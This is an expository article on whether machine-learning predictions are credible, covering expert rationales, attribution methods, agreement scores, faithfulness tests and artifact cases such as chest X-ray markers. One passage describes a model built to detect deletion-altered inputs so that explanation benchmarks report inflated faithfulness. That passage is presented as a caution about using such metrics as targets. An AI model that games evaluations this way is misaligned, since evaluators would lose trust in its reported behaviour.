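# Credibility of model predictions: checking and training explanations against expert knowledge

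## What it means for a prediction to be credible

A machine-learning model's prediction is credible when the reasons behind it agree with established domain knowledge and that agreement has not made the model less accurate. Credibility matters most in fields such as medicine, where practitioners already know a good deal about what causes or signals an outcome and can check a model's reasons against that knowledge. Accuracy alone does not make a prediction credible, because a model can be right on its test data for reasons that any specialist would reject.

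Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays for a classifier that detects pneumonia. Pneumonia appears in 900 of the films from the first hospital, a referral centre, and in 50 from the second. Technicians at the referral centre place a small metal marker in the corner of every film, while the second hospital uses no markers. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever the marker is present, without using the lungs at all, gets 900 films right at the referral centre and 950 at the second hospital, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Its accuracy on new test films from the same two hospitals would be about the same. At a third hospital, where every film has a marker and one patient in ten has pneumonia, its accuracy would be 10%.

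The marker is an artifact, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no real bearing on the task. A developer cannot detect it from the accuracy figure, but can find it by computing an attribution, which is a score for each input feature showing how much that feature contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores make a heatmap, which here would be brightest in the corner of the film. A radiologist can supply expert evidence, also called a rationale, by outlining the cloudy patch in the lung that justifies the diagnosis. Expert evidence can also be the words that make a movie review negative, or a list of risk factors for an infection. A credibility check compares the attribution with the expert evidence.

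This example closely follows a real case. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and the token's position differed slightly between hospitals.

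Researchers object to such features for different reasons. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and sorted the objections, counting a paper more than once if it raised several. In 126 papers the objection was that the feature stops predicting the label on unseen data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. All of these objections apply to the metal marker, but only some apply to other features. Fur texture, for example, is part of the animal, though people recognise animals more by shape. Researchers usually count the background of a photograph as irrelevant, though cows do tend to stand on grass. A check against expert evidence leaves such questions to a person, so it depends on what that person thinks the task is.

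### Interpretable but not credible

An interpretable model can supply reasons for its predictions. In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) warn that "interpretability does not imply credibility", and they explain this by pointing to correlated features. For example, a linear model of infection risk might include two features that always have the same value, a known risk factor and a ward code. If their weights are *a* and *b*, the predictions depend only on *a* + *b*, so weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) fit the data equally well. The LASSO penalty, a common way to make such a model readable, penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. But that total is 2 in all three cases, so training does not favour the risk factor. The finished model may give a short, readable list of reasons that includes the ward code and omits the risk factor.

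Neural networks have the same problem, though it is less clear-cut. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, cite an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture, and question-answering models whose output hardly depended on the verbs in the question. Explanation methods revealed both faults, but that did not make the models credible.

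### Two definitions

Wang and colleagues call a model credible if it is interpretable, if its reasons agree at least in part with well-established domain knowledge, and if it predicts no worse than other models. They add that the model should agree with expert knowledge only where the data support it, and they concede that any such definition is subjective. Du and colleagues define credible networks as those that can explain their predictions in a way consistent with well-established domain knowledge.

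The most obvious difference is that Du and colleagues' definition doesn't mention performance, although they measure accuracy and want to preserve it. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows why this matters. They predicted which hospital patients would acquire an infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium, from 4,739 yes-or-no variables. Working with infectious-disease experts, they identified 264 of these as known risk factors. A model restricted to the 264 agrees with the experts by construction. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infected patient above a randomly chosen uninfected one, was 0.598, where guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on all the variables, with a preference for the known ones, reached 0.753. The restricted model would be credible by the wording of Du and colleagues' definition, but not by Wang and colleagues' definition.

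The definitions also differ in what they compare. Wang and colleagues compare one list of important features for the whole dataset with the weights of a linear model, for which they give a formal definition. Du and colleagues compare the words that annotators highlighted in each review with an explanation of the prediction for that review. The weights of a linear model *are* the model, whereas the explanation of a network's prediction is a further calculation that can misdescribe the network. An explanation can therefore conform to domain knowledge even if the network doesn't use the correct evidence. Du and colleagues move from the first requirement to the second as if they were equivalent, although they do list fidelity to the model among the requirements for their explanation method.

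D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use "credibility" in another sense in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They apply it to models that people can trust in practice because the models behave as expected in deployment.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The two demands that Du and colleagues combine correspond to two properties of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A credibility check needs a narrower definition of plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, takes one from earlier work, in which an explanation is plausible if it resembles what a human expert would choose as the correct rationale. An explanation can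 have either property without the other, so there are four possibilities for the X-ray classifier.

| | Heatmap on the lung (plausible) | Heatmap on the marker (implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier uses the lung. The radiologist accepts it, correctly. | The classifier uses the marker. The radiologist rejects it, correctly. |
| **Unfaithful** | The classifier uses the marker. The radiologist accepts it, wrongly. | The classifier uses the lung. The radiologist rejects it, wrongly. |

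The radiologist sees only the heatmap, so even a highly skilled one cannot tell the two cells in each column apart. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-provided labels, because both measure plausibility. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

The lower left cell, where an explanation is plausible but unfaithful, is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest it may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. Such explanations are also easy to produce. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will write explanations that people find reasonable, but they may have nothing to do with how the classifier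 works. Training that rewards agreement with expert evidence carries a similar risk. It might make a classifier rely on the lung instead of the marker, or it might change only the heatmap while the classifier still relies on the marker.

Explanations can also help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model reached its output. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases, a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the outputs with nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights within each explanation were chosen at random.

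There is some evidence that plausible explanations sway experts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model is correct or the interpretation faithful. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with a model's grade and heatmap. The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon who had reached the same grade unaided also counts as agreeing. Earlier work by the same researchers had found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and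 incorrect predictions on two medical imaging tasks. If that holds more widely, a convincing heatmap makes a surgeon more likely to accept a prediction even though the prediction is no more likely to be right.

The same paper points out that any agreement score depends on both the model and the method used to explain it. If a developer retrains the model and keeps the explanation method fixed, a higher score may mean that the model has learned better features. But changing only the method can also raise the score, without any change in what the model uses.

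### What a credibility check assumes

When a radiologist rejects the X-ray classifier because its heatmap highlights the marker and misses the lung, the radiologist is inferring that the classifier relies on something other than the disease and will therefore fail on new patients. This inference needs three premises.

1. The expert evidence is right and complete.
2. The explanation is faithful.
3. Departing from the expert evidence harms predictions on new data.

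None of them can be taken for granted. Expert evidence can contain mistakes, so that an artifact may pass for a legitimate reason, and it can have gaps, so that a useful feature looks like an artifact. The *C. difficile* result points to gaps, since variables outside the experts' list added a great deal of predictive power. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap when they predicted deaths in intensive care: 16 known risk factors alone gave an AUC of 0.754, against 0.815 for their model with all 130 variables. (We can't tell from these figures whether the extra variables reflect real causes of illness or habits of the particular hospitals.) Du and colleagues tested both defects in training by corrupting the highlighted words in film reviews. With wrong highlights at a rate of 10%, accuracy on other collections of reviews dropped markedly, while deleting correct highlights did much less damage.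 Bell and Wang observe that the aim of outperforming experts, which is common in medical diagnosis, can also conflict with the demand that a model use only what a human would use.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which will make it wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful outright. They also warn against exempting models that supposedly explain themselves from this evaluation. Researchers had regarded attention, a component of many language networks that weights the words of the input, as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that view. So anyone checking credibility needs some evidence that the explanation is faithful for the model at hand, beyond the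 reputation of the explanation method.

The premise about harm is the most intuitive, but the evidence for it is perhaps the most awkward. Du and colleagues argue that credible networks generalise better because they have learned useful knowledge rather than the quirks of a dataset. Wang and colleagues say more cautiously that credible models may be more robust when correlations shift over time. D'Amour and colleagues cite a case that fits this well, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, possibly including information absent from the photograph, so using it improved accuracy on test images. But in deployment the network would be used to help make the diagnosis, before any ink had been drawn.

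*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports contrary evidence from 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the features with a causal influence on the outcome, then trained models in one domain and tested them in another. On every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both the original domain and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners who want to generalise might as well train the best model they can on all the available features.

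This does not overturn the skin-lesion case. Causal features differ from expert evidence, and restricting a model to a few features is harsher than making it prefer them. More importantly, the harm depends on which new data the model is used on, and Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify this. If the X-ray classifier were used only at the two hospitals that supplied its films, the marker would continue to predict pneumonia, and accuracy would stay at 92.5% until one of the hospitals changed its markers or its mix of patients. The classifier would also continue to miss every pneumonia patient at the hospital that uses no markers.

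## Recording expert evidence and scoring agreement with it

A credibility check needs a record of the expert evidence, an attribution for the model's predictions, and a score for how closely the two agree. Each of these requires choices, and some of those choices can change the result as much as using a different model would.

### Lists, highlights and outlines

The record that takes the least expert work is a single list of features for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues had experts draw the *C. difficile* list from the medical literature. For deaths in intensive care, they took the 15 variables of an existing severity score and added age, which required no new expert work. Because such a list is the same for every patient, it cannot show which factor explains one patient's risk. A yes-or-no list also omits whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. On the hospital data, Wang and colleagues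 compare their lists with the absolute sizes of the model's weights, so a model in which a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk would still appear consistent with the experts' list.

Highlighting words records the evidence for each case separately. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected highlights as extra training data for a film review classifier in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. One of the researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, typically marking eight or nine phrases in each. The guidelines asked annotators to mark enough phrases to support the label convincingly, but did not require them to mark everything and let them skim plot summaries. In a separate trial with four people, labelling and highlighting a given amount of text took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long.

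Letting annotators skip some of the evidence is sensible when their highlights are used for training, but it causes problems when the highlights are used for scoring. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven text datasets with human highlights into a benchmark, and for some of the datasets they paid people to mark all the supporting text. The original highlights cover 7.5% of the text in the film reviews set aside for validation, while exhaustive highlights cover 19.1% in a subset of 50 reviews. A model that used the additional phrases would lose marks for using good evidence if it were scored against the original highlights.

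Highlighting all the evidence in a film review took each annotator about five minutes and cost roughly 70 cents, at $8.50 an hour. Articles on clinical trials needed medical professionals, who took 31 minutes per article at an average cost of $13. DeYoung and colleagues had only one professional annotate each article, so it is unknown how closely a second would have agreed.

Crowdsourcing makes much larger collections possible. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added highlights and written explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 6,325 workers saw the correct label for each pair and followed different highlighting rules for each label. They had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for an implication and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction,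 and for neutral pairs they could highlight only the second sentence. These rules helped filter out careless work, but they also meant that the highlights could reveal the label, because a pair with no highlights in the first sentence must be neutral. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations, which workers had to build from their highlighted words, and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for implications. Workers had often given only one of several necessary reasons. Only one worker annotated each training pair, so these gaps can't be found by comparing annotations.

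Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three workers label each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When a majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label, on average 5.5 words per post. Normal posts have no highlights, so *HateXplain* gives every word in them the same value. This is convenient for training, but the lack of highlights doesn't mean that all words matter equally. It is safer to leave normal posts out of an agreement score or report them separately.

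For images, an annotator can outline a region by hand, producing a mask that marks each pixel as evidence or not. Drawing a box around the region is quicker but includes some background. A round tumour fills at most 79% of the tightest box around it, and a thin diagonal fracture fills far less. A heatmap that highlights only the background inside the box would therefore count as agreement. A tight outline leaves out evidence if the radiologist also compared the lesion with the tissue around it.

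### Whose evidence

Annotators disagree about evidence even when they agree on the label. In Zaidan and colleagues' trial, the most thorough annotator marked 11.4 phrases per review and the least thorough marked 5.0. The first marked at least part of 80% of the second's phrases, but the second marked at least part of only 40% of the first's. Much of this disagreement is about how much to highlight, but some is about which verdict a passage supports. One annotator cited a sentence conceding a film's "numerous flaws" as support for a positive verdict, and another cited part of the same sentence for a negative one.

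DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for six of their seven datasets. The scores range from 0.62 to 0.85. For three of these datasets, kappa measures each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes their own vote, which inflates the score.

Labels can be doubtful too, which casts doubt on the highlights that justify them. Agreement between workers on HateXplain was 0.46 on a similar scale, and on 919 posts all three workers chose different labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers with a background in hate speech detection re-examined 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the official label. They judged 335 of these to be problematic cases, which is 17% of the full test set of 1,922 posts. Because they looked only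 at the model's apparent failures, they could not find apparent successes that also depended on doubtful labels.

When annotators differ systematically, the choice of annotators affects which model looks credible. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) recruited people from six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnic categories, and kept the answers of 744. Each annotator chose a label for a sentence or question and then highlighted the words that supported it. Most earlier projects gave annotators the correct label, but Jakobsen and colleagues argue that people are bad at explaining choices they did not make.

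Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only where all six groups had chosen the same label, and still found differences. Young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups on the two sentiment datasets. The researchers then computed attributions for 16 language models. On the sentiment data, the attributions matched older annotators' highlights better than younger annotators', except among white annotators on one dataset. Averaged over the models, the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on a score whose mean was only 0.29. A model's accuracy for a group did not predict how well its attributions matched that group's highlights.

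The study collected only one annotation per sentence from each group, so it cannot measure how much two people from the same group would disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a review of work on annotator disagreement, warns that demographic differences explain only part of such disagreement. It cites a finding that race, but not gender or education, helps to predict disagreement about hate speech.

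The practical remedy is to keep each annotator's mask, because merging the masks discards information and can be done in several ways. Mathew and colleagues average them, while Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) try both the union and the intersection in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. With separate masks, a developer can score a model against each annotator and check whether the conclusion stays the same.

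### Do the highlighted words suffice?

If expert evidence justifies a label, a model should be able to predict the label from the evidence alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets with the language model RoBERTa. They trained it on full texts and tested it on only the words highlighted as evidence, then repeated the test after training on highlighted words as well. Judged by accuracy, the highlights did well for film reviews, fact-checking and reading comprehension, had mixed results for e-SNLI, and did poorly for short review snippets and personal attacks on Wikipedia. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two highlights-only tests gave higher accuracy than the full text.

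Zaidan and colleagues' results on film reviews appear to show the opposite. They trained a linear classifier that used only which words occur in a review. It did worse when trained on the highlights alone than when trained on everything except the highlights, and both versions did worse than one trained on full reviews. But Zaidan and colleagues tested on complete reviews, whereas Carton and colleagues cut the test reviews down to the highlights.

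That difference matters because the annotator knew the correct label and marked only phrases that supported it. A review with a page of complaints and a final recommendation of the film is reduced to a short string of praise, which is easy to classify. High accuracy on highlighted text therefore overstates what the highlights contribute, since the annotator did part of the classification by choosing them. In e-SNLI, the rule for neutral pairs reveals the label even more directly.

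Highlights can also leave out information a model needs. In one fact-checking example from Carton and colleagues, the claim was about the year an album came out, but the annotator did not highlight the album's title. A person who had just read the passage would hardly notice the omission, but a model given only the highlights cannot connect the date with the album.

### Extracting the explanation

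Agreement scores compare the expert's evidence with the output of an attribution method. Five common methods are listed below, where *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a class and *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*.

| Method | Attribution of feature *i* | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | *w*ᵢ for the whole model, or *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ for one case | A relevant feature whose weight has gone to a correlated one |
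| Input gradient | ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, often multiplied by *x*ᵢ | A feature whose effect has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα, for a baseline input *b* | A feature whose value equals its baseline |
| Word omission | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*) | A word whose information another word repeats |
| Attention | The weight that the model's attention layer gives to position *i* | Whether a word counts for or against the class, and which words its representation draws on |

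Input gradients, omission and integrated gradients can give very different attributions for the same prediction. Suppose a film review contains two negative words, and the model's score for "negative" is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. The score is *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), with both features equal to 1 for this review. The input gradient is zero for both words, because a slight change in either leaves the score at 1. Omission also gives zero for both, because the other word remains. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from an empty review to the real one. The score rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second, so each word receives 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the score. A developer using either of the first two methods would wrongly conclude that the model had used neither word.

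The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. If the baseline for an X-ray is an all-black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even where darkness is a sign of disease, as it is around a collapsed lung. In text, a network represents each word by a vector of several hundred numbers, so the developer must combine those several hundred gradients into one score for the word.

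Du and colleagues also use omission, but they delete phrases instead of single words, because a sentence with one word missing may be ungrammatical and make the model behave oddly. The attribution of a word is the average change in the prediction over all phrases of a fixed length that contain it. If the two damning words were adjacent, two-word phrases would give each 0.5, as integrated gradients does. This method blurs the attributions somewhat, since a neutral word beside a single decisive one would get half the decisive word's score. For long documents, Du and colleagues delete whole sentences and get one score for each.

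Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because they need no extra calculation. But by the time the attention layer weights a position, earlier layers have usually mixed information from other words into it. DeYoung and colleagues suggest this is probably why attention weights don't generally explain predictions faithfully.

### Scoring the agreement

Take a text of four words, of which an expert has highlighted the first two. The expert mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). Two models receive these attributions, which add up to 1:

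- Model A: (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10)
- Model B: (0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.05)

**Average precision** depends only on the ranking. For each expert word, we compute the fraction of words ranked at or above it that are expert words, then average these fractions. Model A ranks the expert words first and second, which gives 1/1 and 2/2, so its average precision is 1. Model B ranks them second and third, which gives 1/2 and 2/3, for an average of 0.58. Wang and colleagues apply this measure to their hospital data. DeYoung and colleagues use a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

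**Intersection over union (IoU)** measures the overlap between the expert's words and the model's top *k* words, where *k* is usually the number of words a person would highlight. It is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Model A's top two words are the expert's two, so its IoU is 1. Model B's top two are the third and second words. Only one of them is also the expert's, and the two sets contain three different words in total, so its IoU is 0.33. Jakobsen and colleagues count a text as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5 and report the proportion of matches, so an IoU of 0.5 counts the same as an IoU of 1. They also use the token-level F1 score, which combines the fraction of selected words that are expert words with the fraction of expert words selected.

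The **share inside the evidence** is the sum of the attributions on expert words divided by the sum of all attributions. It is 0.70 for model A and 0.35 for model B.

Model A scores perfectly on both average precision and IoU, though 30% of its attribution lies outside the evidence. Attributions of (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23), which barely favour the expert words, would also score perfectly, but the share of attribution inside the evidence would fall to 0.53. The share can mislead too, because a model that put all its attribution on the first word and none on the second would have a share of 1 while using only half the evidence. A ranking score and a share together cover most cases. Attributions can also be negative, so the developer has to decide whether to use absolute values or only positive ones before computing a share. Positive values fit best if the experts marked support for a label.

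**Symmetric KL divergence** compares the whole distributions. Let *p* be the attributions and *q* the mask, both scaled to add up to 1, so that here *q* = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The divergence is

½ [ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) + Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ]

where 0 means identical and larger values mean less alike. For model A, the third word contributes 0.20 × log(0.20/0), which is infinite. The same happens for model B, and for any model that puts even a trace of attribution outside the mask. To get a usable number, the developer must replace the zeros with some small value ε and reduce the other entries to compensate. The results below use natural logarithms.

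| Score | Model A | Model B | No preference for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Top-two IoU | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share inside | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Symmetric KL, ε = 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| Symmetric KL, ε = 0.000001 | 1.86 | 4.61 | 3.28 |

Model A scores better than model B with either value of ε. But model A's divergence with the smaller ε is worse than model B's with the larger one, so a divergence can't be interpreted unless the developer reports how they smoothed the zeros. Wang and colleagues use the measure only on artificial data, where they know which features form correlated groups, and compare the weights with the expert list within each group.

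In HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues smooth the averaged masks with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1, so no word ends up with exactly zero. A plain softmax smooths too much. In a post of average length with 5.5 words that every annotator highlighted, those words would receive only about 45% of the total. They therefore add a "temperature" setting that concentrates the distribution on the highlighted words, and tune it on validation data.

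### Testing whether the explanation is faithful

These scores all measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete text and see how the prediction changes. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text, and *R* the words with the highest attribution scores.

- Comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)
- Sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)

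Suppose model A gives its class a probability of 0.90 on all four words, 0.60 when the top two are missing, and 0.85 on those two alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Carton and colleagues reverse this confusing convention, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

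The same formulas can also measure how much the model depends on the expert evidence, without an attribution method, if *R* is the set of words that the expert highlighted. If deleting those words leaves the prediction unchanged, the model may be relying on something else, or the text may contain similar evidence elsewhere. Carton and colleagues describe an abusive comment in which the annotator had highlighted one insult and missed another, so deleting the highlighted one made almost no difference.

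Some of the change in a prediction comes from the deletion itself, because removing words often leaves ungrammatical fragments unlike anything in the training data. Deletion is even harder with images. Zaidan and colleagues point out that turning the highlighted pixels white or black creates new features. Kamp and colleagues prefer to interpret sufficiency as a measure of what the deleted context contributed. It can be negative when that context pushed the prediction in the wrong direction. Across their datasets, sufficiency was positive overall for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, two language models of similar size.

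Comparisons between models are therefore risky. Carton and colleagues found that human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models on five of six datasets, and that both measures could keep changing during training after accuracy had settled. Sufficiency scores also depend partly on a model's default answer. Their model for Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty set of highlights received a nearly perfect sufficiency score.

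Their correction is to compare each change with the change from deleting everything. If model A gives its class 0.50 on an empty text, the largest change to expect is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Its comprehensiveness becomes 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Sufficiency is reversed so that higher values are better, and becomes 1 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.88.

A developer can also inflate sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this by having a model detect texts with deletions, which look different from normal ones, and change its output only on those texts. On the clinical-trial articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random attributions from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. These measures are useful for examining a model that nobody has optimised for them,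 but much less useful as targets.

With that caution, DeYoung and colleagues' results give good reason to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. For each dataset, they explained a single model with attention, gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed best with the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. A developer who chose the explanation method that agreed best with experts would usually have picked attention, which did not have the highest comprehensiveness on any dataset.

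### Baselines and a second method

An agreement score needs a chance baseline. In the four-word example, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.68, because half of the words are expert words and there are only four words to rank. Model B's 0.58 is worse than chance, as are its other scores, though without the baseline it could look like moderate agreement.

The score expected by chance varies widely between datasets. Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.014 on the clinical-trial articles, where evidence is a tiny part of a long text, and 0.594 on a set of short commonsense questions. On those questions, gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544) both scored below chance. Two LASSO models also ranked known risk factors lower than a random order would. In Wang and colleagues' hospital data, 264 of the 4,739 features are known risk factors, so a random ranking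 would have an expected average precision of about 0.057, and the LASSO model scored 0.032. In the intensive-care data, chance is about 0.15 and the LASSO model scored 0.131.

Random scores are the least demanding baseline. If most tumours lie near the centre of the scan, a heatmap that is always bright in the centre will beat random scores without using any information about the patient. Scoring each heatmap against a different patient's tumour outline gives a baseline that accounts for the tumours' typical location. Agreement between annotators shows how high a score to expect. On the commonsense questions, human highlights agreed with the reference highlights at an F1 of 0.65, so it makes little sense to demand 0.9 from a model.

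Finally, a check should use more than one attribution method, preferably methods that fail in different circumstances, such as integrated gradients and phrase omission. The developer should choose them before seeing any scores, and report them all. Jakobsen and colleagues used attention rollout, which accumulates attention weights across a network's layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the input. On the commonsense questions, they found a significant positive correlation between model size and agreement with human highlights when they used relevance propagation, but a significant negative one when they used attention rollout on the same models and highlights.

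## What a mismatch reveals about reliance on artifacts

A low agreement score shows that an attribution differs from the expert evidence, but not why. In the best-known cases the reason was an artifact, and these cases persuaded many researchers that inspecting explanations is a good way to find artifacts. Experiments in which researchers planted artifacts have been less encouraging.

### Artifacts that explanations exposed

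In the 1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace this rule to a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, but they rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what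 else the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern too, and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspect these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The abstract of a later talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old networks had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain.

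For asthma, the mismatch was in the direction of the effect, which a check against a yes-or-no list of risk factors would have missed.

The husky classifier that Du and colleagues cite was deliberately flawed. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

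This is a large change, but the study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of it may come from the second look. The study also didn't include a good model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have reduced the students' trust in one too.

The same paper has a less artificial example. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity had 94.0% accuracy on test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. The posts contained message headers and authors' names that predicted the label in the posts but not on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at explanations and marked words to delete. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes per person, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

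Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unnoticed artifact in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses very accurately. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

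The network also relied on the padding around aeroplane images, an artifact the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only after grouping similar heatmaps automatically, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

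Many of the medical cases involve chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% from the other. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays from the first two systems only by where they came from would have given an AUC of 0.861.

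The well-known heatmaps of the metal token come from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital system. They show that the token identifies the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues got better evidence about the pneumonia network by resampling the training data to vary how strongly the hospital system predicted pneumonia. When both systems had pneumonia in 5% of cases, AUC was 0.739 on new films from those systems and 0.732 on films from the third. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, with the higher rate at the system that really had more pneumonia, AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from those systems and fell to 0.641 on films from the third.

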